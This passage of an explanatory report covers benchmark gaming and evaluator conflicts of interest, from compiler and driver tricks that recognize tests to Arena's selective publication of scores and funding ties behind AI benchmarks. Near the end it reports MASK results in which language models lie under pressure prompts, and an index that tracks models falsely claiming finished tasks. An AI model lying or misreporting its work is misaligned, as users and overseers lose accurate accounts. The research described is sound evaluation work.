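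Dividing a matrix into blocks is a legitimate technique that also speeds up real scientific software. The problem was therefore mainly that Matrix300 was a weak test, and a ban on optimizations that only improve benchmark scores would probably not have covered the compilers that exploited it. SPEC dropped the program from its 1992 suite.

Retirement became a regular practice. A new suite gives vendors unfamiliar programs, and any tuning that worked only on the old ones loses its value. The intervals between SPEC's processor suites grew much longer, though:

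| Suite | Released | Benchmarks | Approximate years until the next suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU89 | 1989 | 10 | 3 |
| CPU92 | 1992 | 20 | 3 |
| CPU95 | 1995 | 18 | 4 |
| CPU2000 | 1999 | 26 | 7 |
| CPU2006 | 2006 | 29 | 11 |
| CPU 2017 | 2017 | 43 | 9 |
| CPU 2026 | 2026 | 52 | |

SPEC scheduled its 2017 benchmark collection for retirement in November 2026, six months after its successor came out. Compiler engineers had nine years to study it, three times as long as they had with the 1992 collection. The tests have also become harder to game by less than the growing number of benchmarks suggests, because SPEC divides the recent collections into four suites, each with its own score. The 2017 integer score, which many people quote for servers, combines only ten programs. The largest suite in the 2026 collection has 14, and making one of them ten times faster would still raise the suite's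 score by 18%.

The TPC's tests also became less useful over time, and vendors kept finding loopholes in the rules. Morgan (2004), in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon*, recalls that when the price had to include terminals, vendors created special, surprisingly cheap terminals. Later they applied "large systems" discounts of as much as 40 to 50%, which most customers could not get. Clause 0.2 explicitly covered pricing, but these discounts were still making results look better a decade after it passed, when the members finally agreed on stricter pricing rules.

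Some companies sped up their queries on TPC-D, the TPC's test for analyzing large databases, by preparing parts of the test in advance. Critics thought this defeated the purpose, because analysts mostly ask questions that nobody has anticipated. The TPC's members could not agree, so they split the benchmark into TPC-H, which prohibited the preparation, and TPC-R, which allowed it. According to Morgan, the industry shunned TPC-R. The split was arguably the best outcome available, since buyers could see which rule a vendor had followed.

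### Intel's compilers and SYSmark

A consortium can enforce its rules perfectly and still have a test that favors one company. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission settled an antitrust case against Intel in which it had alleged, among other things, that Intel designed its compiler to produce software that ran slower on competitors' processors. Benchmarks built with that compiler would make Intel's chips look better, even if the tester did everything correctly.

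Intel admitted no wrongdoing, but the settlement required it to tell software developers that its compilers might not optimize equally for other companies' processors. Intel also had to provide $10 million to reimburse developers who wanted to rebuild their programs with a different compiler. A benchmark consortium could have chosen another compiler for its own tests, but it had no authority to impose either requirement.

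The next year, a similar suspicion led three chipmakers to leave the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), a consortium whose SYSmark benchmark times office and media software on personal computers. AMD, Intel's main competitor in PC processors, resigned in June 2011 and refused to endorse SYSmark 2012. Nvidia and VIA also left. AMD complained that the new version did not represent how people used their computers and largely ignored the work that graphics processors could do, an area in which AMD was strong. BAPCo replied that each member had one vote and that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the development milestones.

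AMD had an obvious commercial motive for its complaint, and BAPCo's reply shows that AMD had taken part in the process it condemned. But equal votes do not guarantee a neutral test. If most members sell computers with Intel processors, they have little reason to fight over whether the workload is fair to AMD. A company that keeps losing important votes can either accept the result or leave. When AMD, Nvidia and VIA left, BAPCo lost three of the members with the best reasons to scrutinize Intel.

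### The compiler that recognized the test

In early 2024 SPEC rejected an optimization in Intel's compiler that affected more than 2,600 published results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the first of them in February. In a note added to the results, SPEC ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents between formats. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimization, but it kept the old ones in its database for historical reference. The TPC, by contrast, removes noncompliant results from its list.

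Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. One program out of ten would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰) to raise the score that much. The xFusion server mentioned above, one of the affected machines, had a base score of 282. If it got the full 9%, it would have scored about 259 without the optimization.

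ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* found the same pattern by comparing two servers with very similar Intel processors. The newer server had higher clock speeds but was tested with a compiler that lacked the optimization. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on xalancbmk.

The xFusion report shows how long such results could stand. SPEC published the result on April 11, 2023, and a copy generated on January 29, 2024 carries the ruling, so buyers saw the inflated score for more than nine months. The compiler dates from March 16, 2022, at least 22 months before the public note. The full delay was probably longer, since Tom's Hardware lists some earlier compiler versions as affected. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit. The note appeared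 only after Intel had removed the optimization from its newer compiler, which led ServeTheHome to suspect that people at SPEC had found and discussed the problem well before disclosing it.

The compiler's special treatment of one program got past several of the controls at once. The compiler was commercially available to any customer, and every disclosure report listed its version number. The base score used the same settings for all programs in each language, but that did not help because the compiler itself singled out the program. The companies that submitted the results, such as Dell and HPE, may not have known. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's report suggested an innocent explanation, that compiler teams naturally come to favor the programs they use to test each new version. That does not as easily explain the use of advance knowledge of the benchmark's data.

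Disclosure did make the correction possible. Because each report named the compiler version, SPEC could find the affected results years later without rerunning thousands of tests. ServeTheHome could make its comparison because SPEC publishes a score for each program as well as the total.

The rules for the 2026 suites define a benchmark special much more precisely than the TPC's appeal to purpose does. A method counts as one if it recognizes a benchmark by something like its name, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the method needs information that could only have come from the benchmark beforehand. The third criterion closely matches SPEC's allegation about Intel's compiler. A vendor can clear a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method on and off. If a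 method meets both the definition and the speedup test, or neither, the committee has to weigh less objective signs, such as whether the method would plausibly work on other common programs.

This threshold gives both sides something they can measure, but it is generous. A method could more than double the speed of a SPEC program and still pass by speeding up one other program by 2%. Vendors also run the committee that decides difficult cases, and any of them might one day have to defend tricks in its own compilers or chips.

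### What rivals overlook

Scrutiny by competitors works best when a violation gives one company an advantage over the others and can be detected from the disclosure report. A missing disk, an unavailable component or a pricing error is easy to spot and worth reporting. Rivals have less reason to object when a weakness in the test benefits them all. For example, the 111-fold rise in TPC-A results made every vendor's new machines look impressive next to its old ones.

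Members' commercial interests influenced the design of TPC-B, which was essentially the old TP1 under the TPC's supervision. Companies that sold servers and database software wanted the test because it resembled what they sold. Opponents repeated the usual objections to a test without terminals and added that buyers would confuse its results with TPC-A's, since both used transactions per second. The supporters won, and the TPC published the benchmark in August 1990. The case for TPC-B was not purely self-interested, because some of the supporters' customers did buy only a database server, but users and analysts never accepted it as they had TPC-A.

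The cost of taking part also affects which results buyers see. By January 1998 there were 143 official results for TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A, but only 28 for TPC-D, a newer benchmark that was more expensive and complicated to run. In 2004 storage typically made up about half the cost of a TPC-C setup, because the rules from 1992 required far more disks for a fast machine than a real business would buy. A small company may be missing from the list because its product was slow or because it couldn't afford the test.

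The consortia have a reasonable answer to critics who object to vendors helping write the benchmarks that judge their own products. In *Skin in the game*, Cramblitt, SPEC's communications director, argues that users would ideally write the benchmarks, since they are the ones who suffer from slow systems, but they rarely have the time, money or skill. Vendors do, and because competitors have to agree on the benchmark, they keep one another honest. They also need good tests for their own engineering. One developer Cramblitt interviewed, who writes graphics software for a vendor, points out that being fastest on a stupid benchmark is a waste of work.

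That argument explains why vendors would want realistic programs in a suite, and SPEC's long effort to replace toy programs with real applications supports it. It is less persuasive about enforcement, because a vendor may sincerely want a good test and still prefer that nobody look too closely at its own compiler.

Users have some representation. Meta and the telephone company Vodafone, which both buy many servers, belong to SPEC's Open Systems Group. A hospital or a small bank, which might consult a benchmark once every few years, has less reason to join such a group. It would have to pay dues to vote on the TPC's rules, and to help write a benchmark it would have to supply a working representative for as long as the subcommittee existed.

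## What happens when the test itself is a business?

SPEC and the TPC serve their members and don't have to make a profit, but some benchmarks belong to private companies that need paying customers. The customers with the most to spend are often the firms whose products the benchmarks rank.

### Nvidia's quarrel with 3DMark03

In early 2003, the software company Futuremark released 3DMark03, which scored PCs on how fast they drew scenes like those in a video game. PC makers, reviewers and enthusiasts used the scores to compare graphics cards. Hardware makers helped fund 3DMark03 by paying for membership in Futuremark's "beta program", whose members received early versions and commented on the design.

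Nvidia, which was competing with ATI for the lead in graphics chips, left the program in December 2002, according to the graphics website Beyond3D. Nvidia said the new test did not resemble current games. According to the discussion thread *Nvidia Against 3D Mark 2003*, it complained of an unrealistically simple first scene, an inefficient way of drawing shadows, and features that ATI promoted but few games used. Futuremark's Aki Jarvilehto replied that the company had spent 18 months making the benchmark accurate and objective.

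In April 2003 two publications, ExtremeTech and Beyond3D, joined the program (Futuremark, 2003). Members could use a special version of 3DMark03 that let them move the camera, which followed a fixed path in the public version. When members moved the camera off that path on Nvidia cards, parts of the picture were wrong.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) describes eight mechanisms that Nvidia's driver, the software through which other programs use the graphics card, contained for recognizing parts of the 3DMark03 benchmark. In one scene, the driver cut off the sky just beyond the edge of the fixed camera's view, so the card had less to draw. In the same scene, it also replaced the benchmark's instructions for drawing water with faster ones that gave a similar but not identical picture. Futuremark could usually defeat the detection with a trivial change to the benchmark's code, such as swapping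 two of the places where the code stored numbers.

After these changes, an Nvidia card's score fell from 5,806 to 4,679. This was a 19.4% drop, but Futuremark reported 24.1% because it divided by the lower score. The score of ATI's card fell 1.9%, almost entirely because of one scene that ATI's driver apparently also recognized. Futuremark called Nvidia's mechanisms "driver cheats". Nvidia's representative told GameSpot that the beta program cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to join and that Futuremark seemed to have set out to make Nvidia's products look bad (*Nvidia accused of cheating in 3DMark 03*).

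Less than two weeks later, the companies issued a joint press release. In the text that the German site Hartware reproduced, Futuremark now called Nvidia's driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". It also said it would consider writing future tests with separate code for each manufacturer's chips, which is close to what Nvidia had wanted.

Futuremark's new position had a serious technical argument behind it. The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) explains that ATI's best chip calculated colors with 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could switch between 32 and 16 bits, so no setting allowed an exactly equal comparison. That difference might justify rewriting the instructions for the water to suit Nvidia's chip, but not removing the sky outside a camera path known in advance, because a player in a real game can look anywhere. Futuremark changed its description of Nvidia's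 conduct without presenting new measurements, and it defended the patch that had blocked the detection.

The Register thought that Futuremark had already tacitly admitted it couldn't risk antagonizing Nvidia, and suspected that lawyers on both sides had won concessions. Hope of regaining Nvidia as a member and fear of a lawsuit would both have pushed Futuremark to soften its wording, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. Nvidia rejoined the program on August 12, when Futuremark (2003) listed 16 members. Tom's Hardware found that a later Nvidia driver had brought back the optimizations the patch had blocked, and that the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra had risen from 4,729 to 5,715.

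Futuremark made a reasonable case for commercial testers in its audit. It argued that a game developer earns nothing by exposing a cheating driver, whereas a benchmark company's business depends on unbiased results. Its beta program also gave outsiders the movable camera they used to expose Nvidia. The same business model therefore helped Futuremark catch the cheating and gave it a reason to stop calling it cheating.

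### Phones that recognized a benchmark by name

Smartphone makers later used a cruder trick. Shimpi and Klug showed in *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (October 2013) that many Android phones kept a list of benchmark apps. When a user opened a listed app, the phone immediately ran its processor at top speed, whereas it raised the speed gradually for other apps. Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 recognized six of the seven benchmarks Shimpi and Klug checked, and phones from HTC, LG and ASUS recognized some as well.

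Shimpi and Klug measured the effect by running renamed copies of the tests that the phone didn't recognize. On the Note 3, one processor benchmark scored 4.4% higher under its real name, and a graphics benchmark scored between 3% and 10% higher. They couldn't see why companies would risk bad publicity for so little, although they noted that a few percent can decide a comparison between phones with the same chip. They also called the position of Kishonti, a Hungarian benchmark company, tricky because the phone makers it had to keep honest also paid it license fees.

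Futuremark was firmer this time. In November 2013 it removed suspect phones from its rankings under a rule that a device must run the benchmark like any other app (*3DMark delists Android devices with suspicious scores*, 2013). By March 2014 Samsung had issued a software update that complied with the rule, and Futuremark (2014) restored the Galaxy S IV and Note III. Futuremark boasted that no other benchmark developer had delisted any devices when the cheating came to light.

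The next large case arose in September 2018, after the product-testing company UL had bought Futuremark. UL compared the public version of its 3DMark app with an identical private version on three Huawei and Honor phones, and the public app scored up to 47% higher (UL, 2018). UL delisted those three models and, based on AnandTech's testing, a fourth. The next day it published a joint statement with Huawei (UL, 2018). In it, UL called the delisting temporary, commended Huawei's response and said it looked forward to developing new benchmarks with the company.

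The warm tone resembles that of 2003, but UL did not retract its finding. It required Huawei to let all users switch on the high-performance mode themselves before it would restore the scores. UL applied the same rule in April 2026, when it delisted two REDMAGIC gaming phones that scored up to 24% higher in the public app, according to UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026). Nubia, the phones' maker, argued that its scores reflected what the hardware could do with its performance features fully on. Android Authority replied that the phone plainly had different profiles for apps it recognized, which is hard to describe as the user's choice.

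Hardware firms still pay for these tests. UL Solutions' *Benchmark Development Program* offers members access to source code and a say at every stage. Its listed benefits include making sure that new tests "highlight the strengths of your technology". UL charges every member in a tier the same fee, so that nobody can buy extra influence within that tier. It also sells sponsorship, and in *Seasonic joins as a sponsor of the next 3DMark GPU Benchmark* (2026) it promises to display the hardware company's logo inside the test.

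UL's paying members can shape a benchmark in their favor, but they would find it harder to get away with building phones that detect it, because UL can buy a phone in a shop and run a private copy of the benchmark on it without the manufacturer's permission. An AI evaluator can do something similar with a released model, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

### How Arena ranks AI models

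Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes, began as a Berkeley research project in 2023. Users type their own requests, then choose between two anonymous answers or declare a tie. Because they keep asking new questions, a developer can't simply train a model to memorize the answers.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. It estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by *d* points on Arena's scale should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points only about 53%. But when many models have similar scores, 20 points can mean a difference of several places in the ranking.

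### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models, with a sample of contests they collected from the site between January and March 2025.

Their best-known finding is that developers could privately test unreleased models under code names, see how each one scored and publish only the score of the version they released. In the sample, Singh and colleagues identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta in the months before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found no private models from academic laboratories, and inferred that Arena had told only some developers about private testing.

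The researchers then tested the advantage themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them, even though the scores differed only by chance. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Other advantages came from the data. Arena showed some companies' models to visitors far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Developers that run their own models also receive the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture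 that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells AI models and competes with the companies they criticized. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that visitors seldom saw Cohere's model. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the work, as Arena did.

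Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also said that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they did not show a real difference. Arena added that ArenaHard uses an AI model as its judge and has only 500 questions, so a gain there might not carry over to votes by people. It said visitors saw the best models more often because that made the site better to use.

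Several of these points are fair. The margins did overlap, for example, but that supports the researchers' argument about selection, since a developer that publishes the higher of two equivalent scores gains from this kind of error. The claim that the policy was public is weaker. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had written that only publicly accessible models would appear in the ranking. But Arena's reply promised that a *future* version of the policy would explicitly allow developers to test multiple variants, so a small developer reading the old version could easily have missed the opportunity.

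Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had many private scores to choose from, and that choosing among them can raise a score. They did not see those scores, so they could not show how many points Meta gained.

### The best of 27

The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose a developer enters 27 versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,300. The measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the measured scores fall between 1,290 and 1,310. The average of all 27 should be close to 1,300, but the highest will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true score. If the developer publishes only the highest, readers see a score of about 1,320, which is 20 points too high.

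This can happen without anyone falsifying a vote, and the developer may sincerely believe it picked the best version. The first few extra attempts matter most. The expected overstatement is about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten, and only 22 with 50. A competitor that is allowed one entry and has a true score of 1,310 would usually rank below the developer with 27 entries, despite having the better model.

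A standard deviation of 10 is realistic for a newly tested model. One of the identical copies had a margin of error of about ±21 points, and if that was the usual 95% margin, its standard deviation was about 11. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many votes.

Fresh votes are a better remedy. The people who vote after the release don't know which version got lucky, so their votes should average 1,300. If Arena combines them with an equal number of old votes, the score falls to about 1,310. With nine times as many new votes as old, it falls to about 1,302. Discarding the old votes removes the error at once.

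Arena put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as votes accumulated. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger figures, but these are hard to use. The paper reports a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The spread does determine the result, so the existence of a boost is much better established than its size.

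### Llama 4 and the taste of voters

Fresh votes don't stop a developer from designing a model to please voters. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned it to appeal to human voters. Meta labeled the version experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they could use. When they tried the official release, they found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

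The score was wrong for buyers because it came from an experimental model, not the product they could buy. More votes would only have measured that model's popularity more precisely. Arena tightened its rules after the incident.

The problem is harder when the developer releases the same version that voters liked. Arena argues in its reply that helping developers find their best models is one purpose of a good benchmark. That is true if people vote for accurate and useful answers. But if they vote for flattery or confident mistakes, the developer has selected a model that gives those answers, even though its score is reproducible. This matters more for tests of honesty than for tests of programming, where a program either runs or doesn't.

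### Arena's rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated April 30) closes the loophole that Meta used. A developer that wants a score just before a public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. It also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended.

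Arena has not accepted the first recommendation from Singh and colleagues, a ban on withdrawing scores. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version before the test ends. In 2025 Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of perhaps three versions at a time, but Arena's rules set no limit beyond what its systems can handle. Arena defends the practice by saying that AI companies always try many variants privately, and that testing them on its site gives the public some influence.

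If a developer has tested a model anonymously, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after release. In 2025, Arena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models at once. The rule should remove much of the selection error over time, but Arena has replaced its planned figure of 2,000 fresh votes with "enough" and does not say whether it drops the votes from before the release. A preliminary score can also appear on launch day, when journalists and customers are paying the most attention.

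Arena promises that at least 20% of contests will be between two public models, so up to 80% could involve an unreleased one. Arena also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. Each extra private variant therefore gives a developer more data and another chance at a lucky high score.

### Who pays Arena

Arena had no paid product when Singh and colleagues did their study. In September 2025 it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' votes. The public can still use the site for free. In January 2026 the company, then still called LMArena, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it worked with. Its chief executive announced in *$100M in eight months* (Angelopoulos) that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June.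 The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) attributes that revenue to the paid service.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, thinks Arena's rapid growth suggests it has a few large customers. According to Sacra, those customers pay by volume, so Arena earns more when they run more tests and collect more votes. This gives Arena a reason to let customers test many variants privately, since a strict limit could reduce its sales.

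In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). That valuation is about 31 times its annual revenue. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow a lot, and AI developers are among the most likely buyers. One of the two lead investors, Khosla Ventures, was also an early backer of OpenAI.

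Arena introduced an Alignment Index alongside the funding, expanding into behavioral evaluation. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), reports that the index tracks whether models take actions nobody asked for, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect, and that it was taking on that role. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

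OpenAI works with Arena, and OpenAI's models did well. The results would look the same whether Arena favored a customer or the models behaved better on these measures.

### When a developer owns the questions, the ranker or the tools

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became controversial because people learned of it late. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, says that Epoch approached several funders before OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see the problems and solutions, except for a "holdout" set that Epoch keeps back to check for unfair advantage. Epoch is free to evaluate any model and publish the results.

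The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, an OpenAI model whose FrontierMath score drew wide attention. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch has admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, also pointed to a statement from Epoch's Elliot Glazer that the holdout set did not exist yet.

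Readers are now more likely to learn of the arrangement. Our World in Data (2026) published FrontierMath scores in April with a note that OpenAI's models were among those tested and that the company had funded the benchmark. According to the same note, only 12 problems are public. Keeping the rest private stops most developers from training on them, but it also gives the company that owns them access its competitors don't have.

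Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which ranks Meta's models alongside those of competitors that have also been Scale's customers. When Meta invested in 2025, Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said it remained independent. A low score for a Meta model would not necessarily hurt Meta's investment, but Meta would profit if Scale's business grew. Competitors would also have to trust Scale with unreleased models or confidential data despite Meta's stake.

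OpenAI went further in March 2026, when it announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a company whose free software lets developers test AI applications for security flaws and unwanted behavior (OpenAI, 2026). It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform for running AI "coworkers". In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo), the founders promised that the software would remain open source and that they would keep serving existing customers. They said that more than 350,000 developers and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 had used it. By June OpenAI was closing its own testing product, Evals, and recommending Promptfoo to its users.

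Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that companies using several developers' models may now see Promptfoo as biased toward OpenAI, even though it still works with models from Anthropic, Google and others. The risk is probably smaller than with a leaderboard, because customers run Promptfoo on their own computers, choose their own tests and can read the code. An owner could still influence which new tests Promptfoo's staff write first and which models they support best, and customers might not notice that a test is missing.

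### Telling bias from opportunity

A fee, a stake or early access gives a developer an opportunity to influence a result. Showing that the developer did so requires comparing results when the commercial tie changes but the quality of the model stays the same. The kind of comparison depends on how the evaluator makes money.

| Organization | Source of money | What it depends on | What would suggest bias |
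|---|---|---|---|
| UL Solutions | Program fees from hardware makers; sponsors | Large manufacturers staying in the program | Lighter penalties for members than for others that broke the same rule |
| Arena | Developers and businesses that pay by volume | Large customers running many tests | Clients' scores rising after they sign, with no such rise elsewhere |
| Design Arena | Contracts with leading AI developers | A few large contracts | Exceptions to the ranking rules that only clients receive |
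| Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | A commission from OpenAI | Future commissions and access | OpenAI's models losing more than others on problems it has not seen |
| Scale AI | Training data sales; Meta's investment | Developers' orders and Meta's support | Changes in method that mainly help Meta |
| Promptfoo | Its owner, OpenAI | OpenAI's product plans | Weaker tests for faults common in OpenAI's models |

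Design Arena, which ranks models on design work, probably has the most concentrated income of the leaderboards. Sacra estimates that its revenue reached an annual rate of $60 million in July 2026, mainly from contracts with developers of frontier models, who pay for private evaluations, data on user preferences, and launch-day benchmarking. Its 5.3 million users pay nothing. Losing one large developer might cost Design Arena a substantial share of its income, while disappointing a thousand users would directly cost it very little. It can't ignore users altogether, though, because it sells data from their votes.

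Of the cases here, Futuremark's retraction comes closest to evidence that commercial pressure changed a verdict. The company had measured the driver's effect, and within two weeks it changed its description of the driver even though the measurement still stood. The threat of a lawsuit could also explain the change. UL's treatment of Huawei is weaker evidence because Huawei had to change its software to get its scores back.

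The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues found at Arena can't be the result of fees for AI Evaluations, because their data end in April 2025, five months before Arena sold any. Arena might have been trying to attract future customers, or it might have wanted to show visitors the most popular models. A similar study of the period since September 2025 would be more informative, especially if Arena published a list of its clients and the date each one signed.

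FrontierMath allows a more direct check. Suppose an OpenAI model solves 40% of the problems OpenAI can see and 30% of the holdout problems, while a competitor's model solves 35% and 33%. The holdout problems may be slightly harder, which would explain the competitor's 2-point drop. Training on the visible problems would be an obvious possible explanation for the other 8 points of OpenAI's drop. But if the holdout set had only 50 problems, the 30% score would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so an 8-point gap on one model would be weak evidence. Epoch would need a larger holdout set, or the same pattern across several OpenAI models, to make a convincing case.

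## Why are honesty and safety harder to score than speed?

Computer makers quarreled over terminals, compilers and camera paths, but they agreed on the unit of measurement, the second. A speed test measures time, and a rival with the same machine and settings should get nearly the same result. An honesty test has no physical quantity to measure, so before it can produce a number, someone has to define dishonesty, write prompts that might provoke it, choose a person or program to grade the answers, and decide what result counts as failing.

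A commercial motive can influence each of these choices without anyone making a false statement. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test whether a customer-service model deceives people about refunds. If the evaluator defines deception as stating a falsehood, a model that dodges every awkward question will pass. Friendly questions will provoke fewer lies than a scenario that gives the model a target for refusing refunds. A lenient grader may treat "refunds are usually possible" as vague where a strict one would call it false. The evaluator can set the passing mark at one lie in 20 conversations or one in 1,000. The report could describe all four choices accurately, but a reader would still not know how the model would have done under other reasonable choices.

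### Separating lies from mistakes

The first difficulty is defining honesty, which people often confuse with accuracy. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be mistaken rather than lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is intended to make someone accept it as true. They complain that developers often present accuracy tests as honesty tests. A larger model has learned more facts, so it scores higher on these tests whether or not it is more honest.

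MASK comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which Meta now partly owns. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so as a working definition MASK treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model's answers conflict, they record that it has no belief, so nothing it says on the subject can count as a lie.

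The testers also give the model a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to say something false. People wrote these prompts by hand, partly because stock names like "ABC Company" can make a scenario look like a test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. In one, the model has already said something false and must either stand by it or retract it. In another, the model's private instructions contain certain facts but encourage it to tell the user a different story.

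A judge model (an AI model that grades another model's answers) then reads each response and records which version of the proposition the response asserts, if any. A response that only reports what "some people say" counts as no clear answer. A simple program compares the two records. If the model put the poverty rate above 5% when asked neutrally and below 5% in a press statement, it lied. If it put the rate below 5% both times, it was wrong but honest.

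Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. The ten in their main list lied on between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer now, but the correlations are still useful because they show that a test of knowledge can give a misleading picture of honesty.

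The headline score also depends on what counts as a lie. MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied in 27% of cases, scored 73%. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often became evasive under pressure or had no consistent belief. Anthropic could have accurately advertised the 73%, even though the model was explicitly honest less than half the time, as a competitor could have pointed out.

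Some of this could reasonably be seen as obedience rather than dishonesty, since a model whose company instructions tell it to mislead the public may be playing its assigned part. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not check for it separately. Ren and colleagues tried to validate their labels by asking GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is decent evidence that the test picks up statements a model would label false, though it comes from a single model. MASK also does not measure lies of omission, so a model that described a used car in detail but left out the failed brakes would score well.

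### What should a wrong answer cost?

Many buyers worry less about lies than about hallucinations, false statements a model makes up and presents as fact. A model can avoid them by declining to answer, so the evaluator has to decide how to score a wrong answer relative to no answer.

Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong, and declines 50. A right answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. A therefore scores 60 − 30*p*, and B scores 45 − 5*p*. The scores are equal when 15 = 25*p*, or *p* = 0.6. A leads if the penalty is smaller than that, and B leads if it is larger.

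The evaluator can't determine *p*, the penalty for a wrong answer, by experiment, because the right value depends on what the model is for. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, guessing always helps. With a penalty of one point, the chance has to be above 50%. A hospital that wanted the model to be 95% sure before giving a drug dose would need a penalty of 19 points, whereas someone writing a pub quiz might want no penalty. An evaluator whose best client makes models like A could choose 0.5 and defend that choice respectably.

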